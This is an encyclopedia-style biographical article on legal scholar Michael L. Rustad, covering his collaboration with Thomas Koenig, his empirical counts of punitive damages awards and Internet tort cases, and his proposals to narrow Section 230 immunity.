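# Michael L. Rustad, scholar of tort and Internet law

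## Education, career and work with Thomas Koenig

Michael L. Rustad is an American legal scholar who holds the Thomas F. Lambert Jr. chair at Suffolk University Law School in Boston, where he co-directs the intellectual property concentration. He trained as a sociologist before he became a lawyer. Around 1990 he began his first large legal project, a count of punitive damages, which American courts sometimes order a wrongdoer to pay on top of the victim's loss. He has since written about data theft, software contracts, social media, smart home devices and driverless cars, much of it with Thomas H. Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University.

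In his work on both punitive damages and driverless cars, Rustad has asked whether lawsuits can make injuring people expensive enough that companies take more care. The question is more pressing for software because its makers usually sell it under contracts that shift the risk to the buyer, and because programs now run machines that can kill. He published a two-part empirical study of software licenses in 1994 and 1995, the same years as some of his main articles on punitive damages.

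### The terms of tort law

Suppose the blade guard on a hobbyist's table saw springs open in the middle of a cut, and the hobbyist loses two fingers. The hobbyist could sue the manufacturer in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The hobbyist's own lawyer brings the case, rather than a prosecutor, and the hobbyist can win money, but nobody goes to prison.

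A plaintiff can win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Many American lawyers decide how much care is reasonable with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift, hit a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller holed it. The barge's owner had left nobody on board who might have limited the damage, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether that was careless. In *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches* (2007), Rustad and Koenig give the test as B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

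If the saw's weak latch will maim one buyer in 20,000, and each such injury costs $200,000, the expected loss is $10 per saw. Leaving out a stronger latch that costs $3 would then be negligent, but leaving out one that costs $15 would not. Rustad and Koenig concede that the formula is more helpful for analyzing a case than for calculating its result, since the data to fill it in rarely exist.

Products liability is the law on what makers and sellers owe for injuries from defective products. It draws on negligence, strict liability and the promises a seller makes about the goods. Under strict liability, the hobbyist must prove that the saw was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone at the factory was careless. A single cracked latch that a good inspection missed would be enough. Where the complaint is about the design of every saw in the line, courts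 often weigh the design's dangers against its usefulness, a test close to negligence.

If the hobbyist wins, the court first awards compensatory damages for the surgery, missed wages and pain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*, courts can add punitive damages where the defendant's conduct was particularly egregious, and these generally exceed the value of the harm. A manufacturer would not owe them for an honest mistake about a latch, but one that hid a file of earlier amputations and kept selling the saw might well have to pay them, as punishment and as a warning to other manufacturers.

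### From sociology to law

Michael Rustad's faculty page at Suffolk University lists a BA from the University of North Dakota, an MA from the University of Maryland, a PhD from Boston College and two law degrees, a JD from Suffolk and an LLM from Harvard. His first book, *Women in Khaki* (1982), was a sociological study of the American enlisted woman and was nominated for the C. Wright Mills book award. He also wrote a chapter titled "Discrimination Makes Women Soldiers Ineffective" for a 1991 anthology on women in the military, and co-edited a reader on social problems, whose fourth edition came out in 1985.

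After law school he clerked in Denver for William E. Doyle, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and then worked as an associate at the Boston law firm Foley, Hoag and Eliot. According to Breaking Through Power's *Michael L. Rustad*, a speaker's biography, he taught at Wellesley College and Boston College before he became an associate professor at Suffolk in 1988 and a full professor in 1991. In 1987, before he joined Suffolk, he and Thomas Hemnes contributed a paper on the law of comparative advertising to a New England computer law conference.

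In a note to his publication list at Suffolk University, Rustad traces the word "crimtort" to his Harvard LLM thesis and credits Koenig with helping him develop it. The word refers to civil cases that punish corporate wrongdoing much as criminal law would. The manufacturer with the hidden file of amputations is the kind of defendant such cases involve.

### The Lambert chair

By 2001 Rustad held his current chair and directed Suffolk's High Technology Law Program, according to his author's note in Rustad (2001), *Smoke Signals from Private Attorneys General in Mega Social Policy Cases*. He had a personal connection to the chair's namesake, who had taught him and shared a cause with him.

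Thomas F. Lambert Jr. became dean of Stetson's law school in Florida at 26. After the war he joined the American prosecution staff at Nuremberg, where he presented the case against Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary. He then taught at Boston University until 1955, when he succeeded Roscoe Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, as editor of the *NACCA Law Journal*. NACCA was an association of lawyers who sued on behalf of accident victims, and it later became the Association of Trial Lawyers of America. In *Recalling Tom Lambert*, the law professor Joseph A. Page (2016) writes that the job involved producing two thick volumes a year of commentary on new injury cases and giving speeches to trial lawyers in all fifty states. Courts were widening liability for accidents throughout the late 1950s and the 1960s, and Lambert gave precedents and arguments to the lawyers who asked them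 to do so. Page admires Lambert and may give him too much credit for a change that many courts made for many reasons. He also records Lambert's epigram that a fence at the top of the cliff is better than an ambulance at the bottom, which best explains what Lambert thought tort law was for.

Lambert taught at Suffolk from 1972 until he died in 1999. In *Foreword to the Thomas F. Lambert, Jr., symposium issue*, Rustad calls him "my teacher and friend" and repeats with approval his term "tort deformers" for campaigners who wanted to limit lawsuits and damages. The issue came out of a conference Suffolk held in Lambert's memory in October 2004. Rustad's allegiance is relevant when reading his empirical work. He has never presented himself as neutral on tort reform, and a biography from about 2010 credits him with writing or co-writing three briefs to the Supreme Court on whether punitive damages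 are constitutional.

*Smoke Signals* shows what Rustad took from this tradition. It is a commentary on Deborah Hensler's proposal to study lawsuits that aim to change an industry as well as compensate its victims. Rustad defended the lawyers who bring such suits as "private attorneys general", private citizens who enforce the public interest. His best example was the Firestone tire. He wrote that lawyers for injured drivers discovered that the treads were separating on Ford Explorers and causing rollovers, and that the federal safety agency relied on their findings when it recalled 6.5 million tires. The lawyers could afford to investigate because of the contingency fee, under which a lawyer takes a share of the winnings and nothing if the client loses.

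Hensler had asked whether the public should entrust such cases to entrepreneurs. Rustad thought that nobody else would take on a powerful industry, but he urged her to study the "seamy side" too, especially the class actions that end with a discount coupon for each customer and millions for the lawyers. The tire case shows that private suits can reveal a hazard that regulators have missed. One commentary with well-chosen examples could not settle how often they do so, or how many bad suits come along with the good ones, because that requires counting. Rustad also had a stake in the argument, as he was of counsel on a friend-of-the-court brief in a tobacco case in Illinois.

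### Teaching, law reform and textbooks

Rustad has taught software licensing since the early 1990s, according to Google Play's *Michael Rustad*, a biography from about 2010. It also lists courses in international contract law, e-business law and complex corporate litigation for Suffolk's program in Budapest, and teaching in Mexico and Sweden. Suffolk's graduating students chose him for the Cornelius Moynihan teaching award in 1997–98, 2001–02 and 2005–06, and he received the school's Thomas J. McMahon award for dedication in 1998–99. Stetson University's *Michael Rustad* (2009) announced that he had shared another Suffolk prize, the Charles P. Kindregan Award for work in advanced legal studies and continuing education. He was spending that academic year as a visiting professor at Stetson, where Lambert had once been dean.

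The High Tech Concentration, which Rustad directed in 2001, later became the Intellectual Property Concentration. In a tribute on a Suffolk University page, Rustad recalls recruiting the patent specialist Andrew Beckerman-Rodau, who suggested the new name and became the program's co-director. Rustad calls the hire the best decision he made as an administrator.

Outside the law school, he worked on texts that shape American commercial and tort law. He is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors whose restatements of the law often guide courts, and he joined its consultative groups on torts and on the principles of software contracts. For the American Bar Association, he sat on a subcommittee on software contracting from 1992 to 1994 and later chaired a task force on Article 2B, a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model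 statute on sales and other business dealings that states adopt individually. Article 2B would have set rules for software licenses. He had sat in on the drafting when he criticized the terms on which companies license software.

His textbooks cover the same fields as his committee work. Those on commercial law include *The Concepts and Methods of Sales, Leases and Licenses* (1998), *Understanding Sales, Leases, and Licenses in a Global Perspective* (2007) and *Software Licensing* (2010, second edition 2013). He also edited *Computer Contracts*, a five-volume treatise that the publisher updates twice a year, with Esther Roditti, and wrote the *E-Business Legal Handbook* (2001 to 2003) with Cyrus Daftary. His tort casebook with Thomas Galligan and others reached its fourth edition in 2007, the year he published *Everyday Law for Consumers* for general readers. *Internet Law in a Nutshell*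 (2009) has gone through several editions, the fifth in 2021 under the title *Global Internet Law in a Nutshell*. *Global Internet Law* (2014) is a longer treatise for students.

### The partnership with Koenig

Koenig joined Northeastern in 1977 and finished his doctorate in sociology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1979. Northeastern University's *Professor Emeritus of Sociology* records that he chaired the department of sociology and anthropology from 2002 to 2008, was a fellow in law and sociology at Harvard Law School in 1995–96, and taught and did research on European Internet policy at the law faculty in Belgrade in 2008–09. He also helped found Northeastern's doctoral program in law, policy and society. One of his courses covers the debate over "jackpot justice", the claim that runaway juries award plaintiffs huge sums, and another covers how computers, including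 artificial intelligence, affect social institutions.

Rustad and Koenig wrote about legal education before they turned to damages and computers. Their first joint publication on Rustad's list, from 1985, was a chapter on Suffolk and the night law school movement. In 1990 they published a study of how Suffolk graduates fared in large New England law firms. Both works dealt with sociological questions about who gets into a profession and how a school gains its reputation. In the abstract of *A Hard Day's Night* (2008), reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Hierarchy, History & Happiness in Legal Education* (2008), they describe Suffolk's evening school, founded in 1906, as a deliberate challenge to how established law schools taught and chose their students. Rustad had trained at Suffolk and worked there, so the flattering parts of this account need some outside support. The theme of outsiders using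 the law against more powerful people carried over into the pair's later work.

Rustad and Koenig were working together by 1990, when they published a first research report on punitive damages in products liability. By 1993 they had published articles on the history of such awards, state laws that restricted them, and the misuse of social science in briefs to the Supreme Court. They published an article on the effects of tort reform on women in 1995 and one on crimtorts in 1998. Their book *In Defense of Tort Law* (2001) drew much of this work together and called for measures against cybercrime that targets consumers. Between 2004 and 2007 they wrote about lawsuits over harm on the Internet and about careless data security, and in the following decade about the contracts that social networks impose on their users. In November 2016 they published a short piece titled "Driverless Cars Should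 Not Receive a Liability Free Pass".

*Global Information Technologies: Ethics and the Law* (2018), a 447-page textbook with a teacher's manual nearly as long, was their largest joint work after *In Defense of Tort Law*. Their last series of joint articles concerned false information online and Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. They published an article on COVID-19 misinformation in April 2020. In 2021 they proposed an exception to the statute for disinformation about public health, and in 2022 they argued for a notice-and-takedown duty, which would require a service to remove certain material once someone had alerted it. Rustad wrote his more recent articles alone or with other co-authors. They include a long article on driverless cars (2022), a study with Layth Hert of smart home devices (2024), and a 2025 article that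 returns to punitive damages in products liability and covers the subject up to 2024.

There is little evidence that Koenig handled the data and Rustad the law. Rustad was also a sociologist, and he was the sole author of the 1992 *Iowa Law Review* article that tested anecdotes about punitive damages against data. Koenig, whose doctorate is in sociology, published a law review article of his own in 2019 on abusive terms in the contracts for Internet-connected toys. The author's note to their 2007 article on data security lists each man's post but not how they divided the work. Rustad brought law degrees, time in practice and experience on drafting committees to the collaboration, while Koenig brought a career in a sociology department and, after his time in Belgrade, some firsthand knowledge of how Europe regulates the Internet.

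## Counting punitive damages awards

In 1989 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that punitive damages awards were "skyrocketing". Companies and their lawyers had made the same complaint for years, and had figures to support it. In business and contract cases in Cook County, which includes Chicago, the average punitive award rose from $9,000 in the early 1960s to $624,000 in the early 1980s, in 1984 dollars. Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green (2023) cite those figures in *Unfinished Business*, a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, along with the most notorious case of the period. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over the Pinto, a car that Ford allegedly knew was prone to catastrophic fires. The trial judge later cut the award to $3.5 million.

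The law professor Marc Galanter collected popular complaints about the tort system. A Mobil advertisement called it "a grand jackpot", and former Vice President Dan Quayle's memoirs described a homeowner who keeps the baseball that broke his window as evidence and sues the neighbor, the ball's manufacturer and the glassmaker. Galanter (1996) observed in *Real World Torts* that critics were making several claims at once: Americans sue too readily, juries dislike rich defendants, awards are arbitrary, and the cost holds back the economy. Rustad set out to check a small part of this by studying how often American courts awarded punitive damages over defective products, and for what conduct.

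### The awards of 1965 to 1990

Rustad published the results as a book, *Demystifying Punitive Damages in Products Liability Litigation* (1991), and then in the *Iowa Law Review* in 1992. No official register of punitive damages awards existed, so he searched legal databases and jury verdict reporters (commercial services that summarize trial results for lawyers) for products liability awards from 1965 to 1990. He found 355, or about 14 a year nationwide, and they were rare for every product except asbestos.

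Three in four of the awards rested on a failure to warn of a known danger or to fix one. In the earlier table saw example, those are the cases where the company had a hidden file of amputations. One would expect this pattern if juries were applying the law properly. It is weaker evidence that they got the facts right, since a jury that misread the evidence would also have found that the company knew of the danger.

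Trial or appellate judges reversed or reduced half of the awards, according to the Iowa article as cited in *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, a page from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on lawsuits. Rustad's side of the debate takes this as proof that existing controls work. A company lawyer could reply that it means juries went too far half the time, and that a defendant has to pay for an appeal to find out whether an award will stand.

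In 1993, Rustad and Koenig followed the count with a study of state tort reforms. States that had restricted punitive damages had fewer awards and smaller typical verdicts, and plaintiffs there collected a smaller share of what they were awarded. But punitive damages were also very hard to win and collect in states that had passed no reforms, so Rustad and Koenig concluded that something other than legislation was already limiting them. Because the comparison is a correlation, it cannot separate the effect of a new statute from that of local opposition to large awards among both legislators and jurors.

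### Missing cases and missing denominators

A total built from verdict reporters is a minimum. Vidmar and Holman (2010), in *The Frequency, Predictability, and Proportionality of Jury Awards of Punitive Damages*, used the same kind of source and warned that reporters are selective about the cases they include. If the reporters had missed half the awards, the true figure would be 28 a year, which is still small for a country the size of the United States, so the omissions are unlikely to conceal an explosion of awards in products cases. The omissions distort averages more, because a service that sells news to lawyers has more reason to print a $10 million verdict than a $10,000 one.

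A harder problem is that Rustad had no full count of the trials in which juries could have awarded punitive damages, so the figure of 14 awards a year can't show how freely they did so. Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues showed in *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages* (2010), using court records from 156 counties, that the rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. Earlier studies had found punitive awards in 3 to 5 percent of the trials that plaintiffs won. The 2005 records were the first to note whether the plaintiff had asked for punitive damages, and only about one winning plaintiff in ten had. About 30 percent of those who asked received them.

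Out of 1,000 trials won by plaintiffs, then, roughly 100 involved a request for punitive damages and 30 ended in an award. Someone defending the system can truthfully cite the rate for all plaintiffs' wins, 3 percent, but the rate relevant to a company that has just lost a trial in which the plaintiff sought punitive damages is 30 percent. In Florida between 1989 and 1998, juries awarded punitive damages in almost 90 percent of the cases in which they had to decide the question. The Florida data came from a verdict reporter, which may have overrepresented plaintiffs' victories, but much of the difference probably comes from weak claims dropping out before they reached the jury.

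Counts of verdicts leave out settlements. Mobil argued in its advertisement that the known awards were "just the tip of the iceberg", because companies paid settlements to avoid the risk of a larger award. Settlements after a verdict can also erase punitive awards. A 1992 New York law entitled the state to a share of punitive damages, but in the law's first ten months the state collected $15,000, from four orders or judgments. The Center for Justice & Democracy cites a report that attributed the low yield partly to the law itself, which gave both sides a reason to settle after the verdict and label none of the money punitive. However, researchers who read the files of more than 25,000 tort suits in six Georgia counties found a demand for punitive damages in 14.7 percent of them, so most defendants there were not negotiating under an explicit threat of such damages.

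Rustad also counted awards in a field where they were scarce. According to *Punitive Damage Awards in Financial Injury Jury Verdicts*, a RAND study by Moller, Pace and Carroll (1997), almost half of all punitive awards came in cases about money, such as disputes over insurance or employment contracts. Juries awarded punitive damages in under 4 percent of civil verdicts overall, but in about 14 percent of verdicts in these contractual and commercial disputes. The alarming Cook County averages also came from business cases. Rustad's count of 355 awards is evidence against the claim that juries were ruining manufacturers, but it has little bearing on whether juries were too hard on insurers.

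### The charge of bias

The Roscoe Pound Foundation, which published the 1991 book, had close ties to the trial lawyers' association for which Lambert had edited a journal. The association's members earned fees from the awards that Rustad was defending. A 1992 *ABA Journal* article, which appears in Suffolk University's list of Rustad's publications, was headlined "Punitives Under Control; but Tort Reform Boosters See Bias in Study Findings".

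Rustad and Koenig answered in 1993 with "The Supreme Court and Junk Social Science". They accused business groups of selective distortion in their amicus briefs, which outsiders to a case file to advise the court. That year they also replied to a critic in "The Myth of the Punitive Damages Explosion". Rustad continued the argument in the *Legal Times* in 1994, attacking the Washington Legal Foundation's use of social science data. He later estimated that business groups had filed scores of such amicus briefs by the end of the century.

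Corporations also funded research on punitive damages. Exxon helped to fund work by W. Kip Viscusi, an economist then at Harvard Law School, while it was appealing a jury's award of $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that Viscusi's article advocated abolishing punitive damages against corporations in environmental and safety cases, and disclosed the grant in a footnote. Exxon also helped to fund experiments by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and others, who gave mock jurors the same hypothetical case and measured how much their awards varied.

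A sponsor's interest is a good reason to examine a study's methods closely, but it does not show which way the study is wrong. If Rustad's total were badly off, a critic could easily refute it by producing the missing awards. Sponsorship can more easily influence the choice of question. The trial lawyers' foundation published a count of a rare event, while Exxon helped to fund experiments on whether jurors agree with one another, and both sets of results could be correct.

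### Medicine, gender and crimtorts

In 1995 Rustad and Koenig argued that punitive damages in medical malpractice cases were a remedy against "amoral corporations", such as the companies that run hospitals and nursing homes, more than against individual doctors who were "moral monsters". Separate research supports at least their view that the awards were rare. The legal psychologist Neil Vidmar studied malpractice suits in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and found 109 that went to trial. Plaintiffs won 21 of them, and juries awarded punitive damages in two.

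In their other major article of 1995, "His and Her Tort Reform", Rustad and Koenig argued that legislative caps on damages, which look neutral because they apply to everyone, fall harder on women. Women had won punitive damages over contraceptive devices and other products made for their bodies, and over sexual abuse by people treating them. A woman left infertile may have lost little in wages, so the damages that reformers wanted to restrict could be most of what she stood to recover. The argument depends on how a statute treats each kind of damages, since a limit on punitive damages alone would not reduce her compensation for pain.

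"Crimtorts as Corporate Just Deserts" (1998) supplied a theory for the counts. Rustad and Koenig saw a large area between criminal law and tort law, made up of cases in which a company has endangered thousands of people and no prosecutor has acted. A private plaintiff who wins punitive damages in such a case does some of the prosecutor's work. But the company gets few of a criminal defendant's protections, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, and several plaintiffs can punish it for the same decision. Rustad acknowledged the problem of repeated punishment in a 2005 footnote, noting a federal judge's 1967 warning that hundreds of awards against one drug company could amount to "overkill".

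*In Defense of Tort Law* (2001) made these studies part of a general argument for civil lawsuits. Eisenberg and colleagues later cited the book and the 1995 work among studies suggesting that punitive damages tend to go to appropriate cases. That conclusion is less certain than a count of awards because someone has to judge which cases were appropriate, usually from a summary of a trial that the plaintiff won.

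### Checking the findings against court records

The best test of Rustad's conclusion came from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, a federal project that collected data directly from court clerks rather than from verdict reporters. In *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues analyzed thousands of trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001 and found no increase in the level of awards. Judges and juries also set punitive damages at about the same ratio to compensatory damages, which is evidence against blaming excessive awards on inflamed jurors.

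Vidmar and Holman used the 2005 round of the survey and added cases from nine states. They concluded that the pattern of awards contradicted common claims about punitive damages, especially in products liability. They also cited earlier findings from Florida, where 20 products liability cases over ten years produced 16 punitive awards. That rate, fewer than two a year in one of the most populous states, is consistent with Rustad's national figure.

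The researchers who did this checking had ties to the dispute. Vidmar and Holman published in Suffolk's own law review and thanked Rustad for his comments and encouragement, and Vidmar had joined a brief supporting a plaintiff who won punitive damages from Philip Morris. Eisenberg had used the survey in an expert report for a possible claimant. But the clerks' records were open to everyone, and the Chamber, whose paper focuses on very large awards, does not dispute there that most awards are modest.

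Tager and colleagues concede that no dataset captures all punitive awards since the mid-1990s, even for a single jurisdiction. They therefore counted verdicts with at least $25 million in punitive damages. They found between 16 and 33 a year from 2016 to 2022, excluding the two pandemic years. The median of these awards was $35 million in 2017 and more than $87 million in 2022.

The count shows that huge awards now happen regularly, and one of them may matter more to a defendant company than a hundred small ones. It is much less reliable as evidence of a trend, because the authors took cases up to 2019 from published lists of top verdicts and an earlier Chamber dataset but relied more on news coverage for later years. Part of any change could come from that change in sources. A median of only the awards above $25 million also doesn't measure the size of a typical award.

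Viscusi's list of awards of $100 million or more is better evidence of growth at the top. He found 64 of them between 1981 and 2004, just over half from 1999 to 2003. The number of such awards can rise while the typical award stays the same, and the two sides have put much effort into refuting claims about different parts of the same distribution. They do conflict on judicial review. Rustad found that judges cut or reversed half of all awards, but Tager and colleagues cite a study of 318 federal appellate decisions from 2004 to 2012 in which only 21 percent of the awards were reduced. The studies cover different courts, decades and kinds of case, so Rustad's figure is not a reliable description of review today.

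Recent counts of "nuclear verdicts", those above $10 million, are not comparable with Rustad's old count of punitive damages awards, because a nuclear verdict may consist entirely of compensation. Insurance Journal's *Nuclear Verdicts Go Boom, Increase 40.7% in 2025* (2026) reported 29 such verdicts in product liability in 2025, worth $12 billion in all. The number of verdicts is twice the yearly number in Rustad's count.

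### The Supreme Court

While researchers argued over how common punitive damages awards were, the Supreme Court was developing constitutional limits on their size. In 1991 it upheld an award of about four times the compensation but called it "close to the line". Two years later it let stand $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. In *Honda Motor Co., Ltd. v. Oberg* (1994), the Court struck down an Oregon rule that prevented judges from reducing an award because it was too large. A jury had awarded $5 million in punitive damages to a man hurt when his three-wheeled vehicle overturned. Justice Stevens based the decision on two centuries of English and American practice, so it did not depend on whether awards were becoming more frequent.

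By 2003 the Court had said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Rustad (2005), in *Happy No More*, thought it misunderstood the purpose of punitive damages. He described three stages in their history. They began in eighteenth-century England as a check on government, when a jury gave a printer almost 300 times his weekly wage after the king's agents had held him for six hours and fed him beefsteaks and beer. They then served to punish personal insults and assaults, and finally corporate wrongdoing. Rustad accused the Court of "judicial miniaturism", meaning that it measured each award against the harm to one plaintiff and ignored everyone else the company had endangered. He also argued that states should be free to experiment, and that 40 of the 45 that allowed punitive damages had already restricted them.

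His article rests partly on the overstated claim that social scientists were unanimous in finding no nationwide crisis. The studies mostly found that awards were infrequent, but Viscusi had already published his list of $100 million awards, and a person can accept all of Rustad's counts and still think the largest awards are out of control.

The Court took roughly that view in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the oil spill case. Justice Souter accepted that research had not found "mass-produced runaway awards" and that the median punitive award was smaller than the accompanying compensation, but he worried about "stark unpredictability". In one set of court data, the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.62, but the mean was 2.90 and the spread was wide. The Court reduced the award, by then $2.5 billion, to about $500 million. In a footnote, it declined to rely on the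 mock-jury experiments because Exxon had helped to fund them. The Harvard blog post *Exxon-tainted research?* quotes the footnote. Some critics thought Souter had followed the studies' approach anyway, according to ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*.

The ratios that troubled Souter came from work by Eisenberg's group, which objected to his use of them. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) pointed out that the extreme ratios came mostly from small cases. The average ratio was about 100 to 1 where compensation was under $1,000, but about 1.5 to 1 where it exceeded $10,000. At 100 to 1, a plaintiff with a $500 loss might collect $50,000, which would hardly threaten a large company. This is a strong answer to the statistic that Souter used, but he was also concerned that a particular defendant could not predict what the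 next jury would do, and the finding does not resolve that.

Rustad returned to the subject in two 2025 articles. In *Punitive Damages in Products Liability Revisited (1991-2024)*, Rustad (2025) covers the period just after his first count ended, when the Court imposed its limits. The other article, written with Abbas Kizilbash, is an empirical study of punitive damages against tobacco companies. The crimtort idea conflicts most directly with the Court's ratios in tobacco cases. In the Philip Morris case, an Oregon jury awarded one smoker's family $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 158 times the compensation recorded by Vidmar and Holman. The Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal in 2009 and left the award in place.

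## Internet lawsuits and the duty to secure software

After their work on punitive damages, Rustad and Koenig began counting Internet lawsuits as well. Their "Cybertorts and Legal Lag" (2003) covered 114 cases from 1992 to 2002 in which the winning plaintiff had brought at least one claim for a cybertort, a tort committed through the Internet or a computer network. Rustad's *Punitive Damages in Cyberspace* (2004) used a wider database for the same years to find out who was winning punitive damages in Internet cases.

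### The database of Internet cases

Rustad had to assemble the cases himself, as he had for punitive damages. He added law firms' websites, treatises, newspapers and companies' filings with the securities regulator to the legal databases and verdict reporters he had used before. The word "Internet" appeared in 1,559 state and federal opinions in 2002 alone, but he dropped cases where it was incidental, such as a dispute over a forestry rule that the government had posted online. He also excluded prosecutions, suits by government agencies, arbitrations over domain names, and small claims, which leave few written records. He coded each punitive award by the type of plaintiff and defendant, the amount, and any change after trial.

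Plaintiffs won money or a court order in 484 cases, including money in 187 and punitive damages in 49. Rustad compared this punitive damages rate, 10 percent of all victories, with under 6 percent in a federal survey of large counties, and concluded that courts awarded punitive damages more readily in Internet cases. The comparison is loose, because county courts mostly hear negligence claims such as car accidents, while all 49 awards in his study were for intentional torts. The punitive awards were modest, with just over half smaller than the compensation in the same case.

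*Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) extended the database to July 2004, bringing it to 562 victories. Disputes over intellectual property, including domain names, made up 58 percent. Tort was the main claim in only 99 cases, though 143 evidently included a tort claim.

| Type of claim | Tort victories, 1992 to July 2004 (143) | Punitive awards, 1992 to 2002 (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Business torts and fraud | 35% | 45% |
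| Defamation | 25% | 29% |
| Trespass to or taking of property | 24% | 10% |
| Invasion of privacy | 6% | 2% |
| Other intentional torts | 6% | 6% |
| Negligence or malpractice | 3% | none |
| Products liability or warranty | 1% | none |
| Claims outside tort | none | 8% |

None of the 49 punitive awards went to a consumer, which Rustad defined as someone buying goods or services for personal, family or household use. Nobody had won punitive damages over a virus, faulty software, undelivered goods or leaked personal data. Individuals won about half the awards, but against employers, neighbors, stalkers and people who had defamed them. One winner was a physics professor in North Dakota whose former student had called him a pedophile online.

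Rustad concluded that punitive damages had become a form of "corporate self-help". His best examples were America Online's suits against senders of junk email. The company relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort for interfering with someone's movable property. In one case the court put America Online's cost at $0.00078 a message and set punitive damages at three times that. The subscribers who had to delete the messages received nothing. Some corporate plaintiffs were also subject to the limits on damages that business groups had lobbied for. An Indiana judge cut a shopping mall company's $10 million punitive award against a website to $50,000 under the state's tort reform statute.

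But Rustad went too far when he called the typical plaintiff a large corporation. By his own figures, national and international companies won 16 percent of the awards and individuals 53 percent. His figures better support the narrower claim that when large companies won, they usually beat small websites or startups, as they did in seven of their eight awards.

Winning a lawsuit also did not guarantee payment. A man who stole the domain name sex.com with a forged letter owed $65 million, including $25 million in punitive damages, and fled to Mexico. Forty-six young men won a $506 million judgment against pornographers who had secretly filmed college athletes in locker rooms, but the defendants never appeared in court.

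By mid-2004 the extended database contained only one case in which a consumer had won a remedy against a company over an online transaction. In another case, a murder victim's estate sued the maker of an electronic tag that the killer had cut off. The estate lost its defective design claim and won only because the maker's website had falsely said that the system would detect any tampering. Rustad and Koenig had predicted new torts to protect consumers online in their 2001 book, but in 2005 they wrote that they had been mistaken.

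### Legal lag and other explanations

Rustad and Koenig attributed the lack of consumer victories largely to legal lag, the delay between a new technology's harms and the law's response to them. Negligence law had developed in response to railway and factory accidents, and they expected courts to eventually adapt it to the Internet in the same way. Negligence and products liability are nearly absent from the table, which fits this explanation.

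It also fits several others, because the database, like the earlier count of awards, leaves out people who sued and lost or never sued. In 2002 the median loss reported to the government's fraud center was $320 for auction fraud and $176 for goods that never arrived. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings would earn about $107 from recovering the median auction loss. Punitive damages of nine times the loss would raise the fee to about $1,070, which might still not cover the cost of tracing a seller abroad. Rustad borrowed the law professor Peter Swire's terms, calling large companies "elephants" that cannot hide from a court and the typical online fraudster a "mouse".

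Some disputes ended without a judgment. A software company whose advertisements imitated computer security warnings settled a class action by agreeing to label them as advertisements. The drug company Eli Lilly settled with eight states after exposing the email addresses of 669 patients, but no patient received damages. Companies also wrote contracts that kept customers out of their local courts. America Online required its members to sue in Virginia, and Nokia sent disputes to an arbitrator in Finland. Some claims were probably weak, since a person annoyed by junk email has little loss to prove.

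Legal lag is an especially poor description of Section 230, which Rustad considered the most important reason for the lack of consumer awards. Congress passed the statute early, in 1996, before most American households were online, and it favored service providers. If the immunity it gave them was the main obstacle, consumers needed Congress to change the law, and waiting for judges to catch up would not help.

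### Removal after notice

In August 2004 Rustad answered a Yahoo! advertisement for a used Porsche at less than half its book value. Shortly before they were due to meet, the seller asked for a 10 percent deposit, writing that his wife needed a heart operation in France. Rustad and Koenig pointed out that if a victim had reported a pattern of such frauds, Yahoo! would have had no duty to remove the seller or even warn other customers.

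Before the Internet, defamation law distinguished between publishers and distributors. A newspaper was liable for what it printed, but a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book it sold was defamatory. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else has posted. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the law also ruled out liability as a distributor, so a service could ignore a complaint without legal risk. Other courts extended the immunity to privacy and negligence claims.

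In 2004 Rustad suggested that a service should lose its immunity if it "knew or should have known" about a wrong on its system and contributed to it by leaving the material up. A year later he and Koenig proposed a narrower rule, under which a service would be liable only if it received actual notice and then failed to act promptly. It would have no duty to monitor what its users posted. They took the idea from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which required services to remove infringing copies on notice to keep their protection, and from the European Union's rules on electronic commerce.

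They argued that the service can usually prevent further harm more cheaply than anyone else. Tort law already makes some people pay for failing to stop a third party's wrong. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman, who also supports liability for service providers, gives the example of a landlord who takes inadequate precautions against crimes that harm tenants.

The court in *Zeran* had already raised the main objection. A service that faces liability for keeping a post, and none for deleting it, will tend to delete whatever anyone complains about. A restaurant could then get a bad review removed by calling it defamatory. Rustad and Koenig responded by proposing that the person who wrote the post get a hearing in federal court and remedies against anyone who demanded removal in bad faith. This would help a newspaper or a company with lawyers, but most reviewers probably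 wouldn't go to court over a deleted review.

The athletes' case also shows that repealing the immunity would not be enough. After the pornographers disappeared, the athletes sued the companies that had hosted the websites, and lost. Rustad and Koenig blamed Section 230, but the appeals court did not decide the statute's exact scope because it found no state law that would have made the hosts liable anyway. Even without the immunity, a victim would need a legal duty to sue on, so the 2005 proposal had to create one.

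Rustad had also placed some hope in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, a 2004 decision in which a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect someone who knowingly passed on a defamatory statement. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2006.

### Health disinformation and the law in 2026

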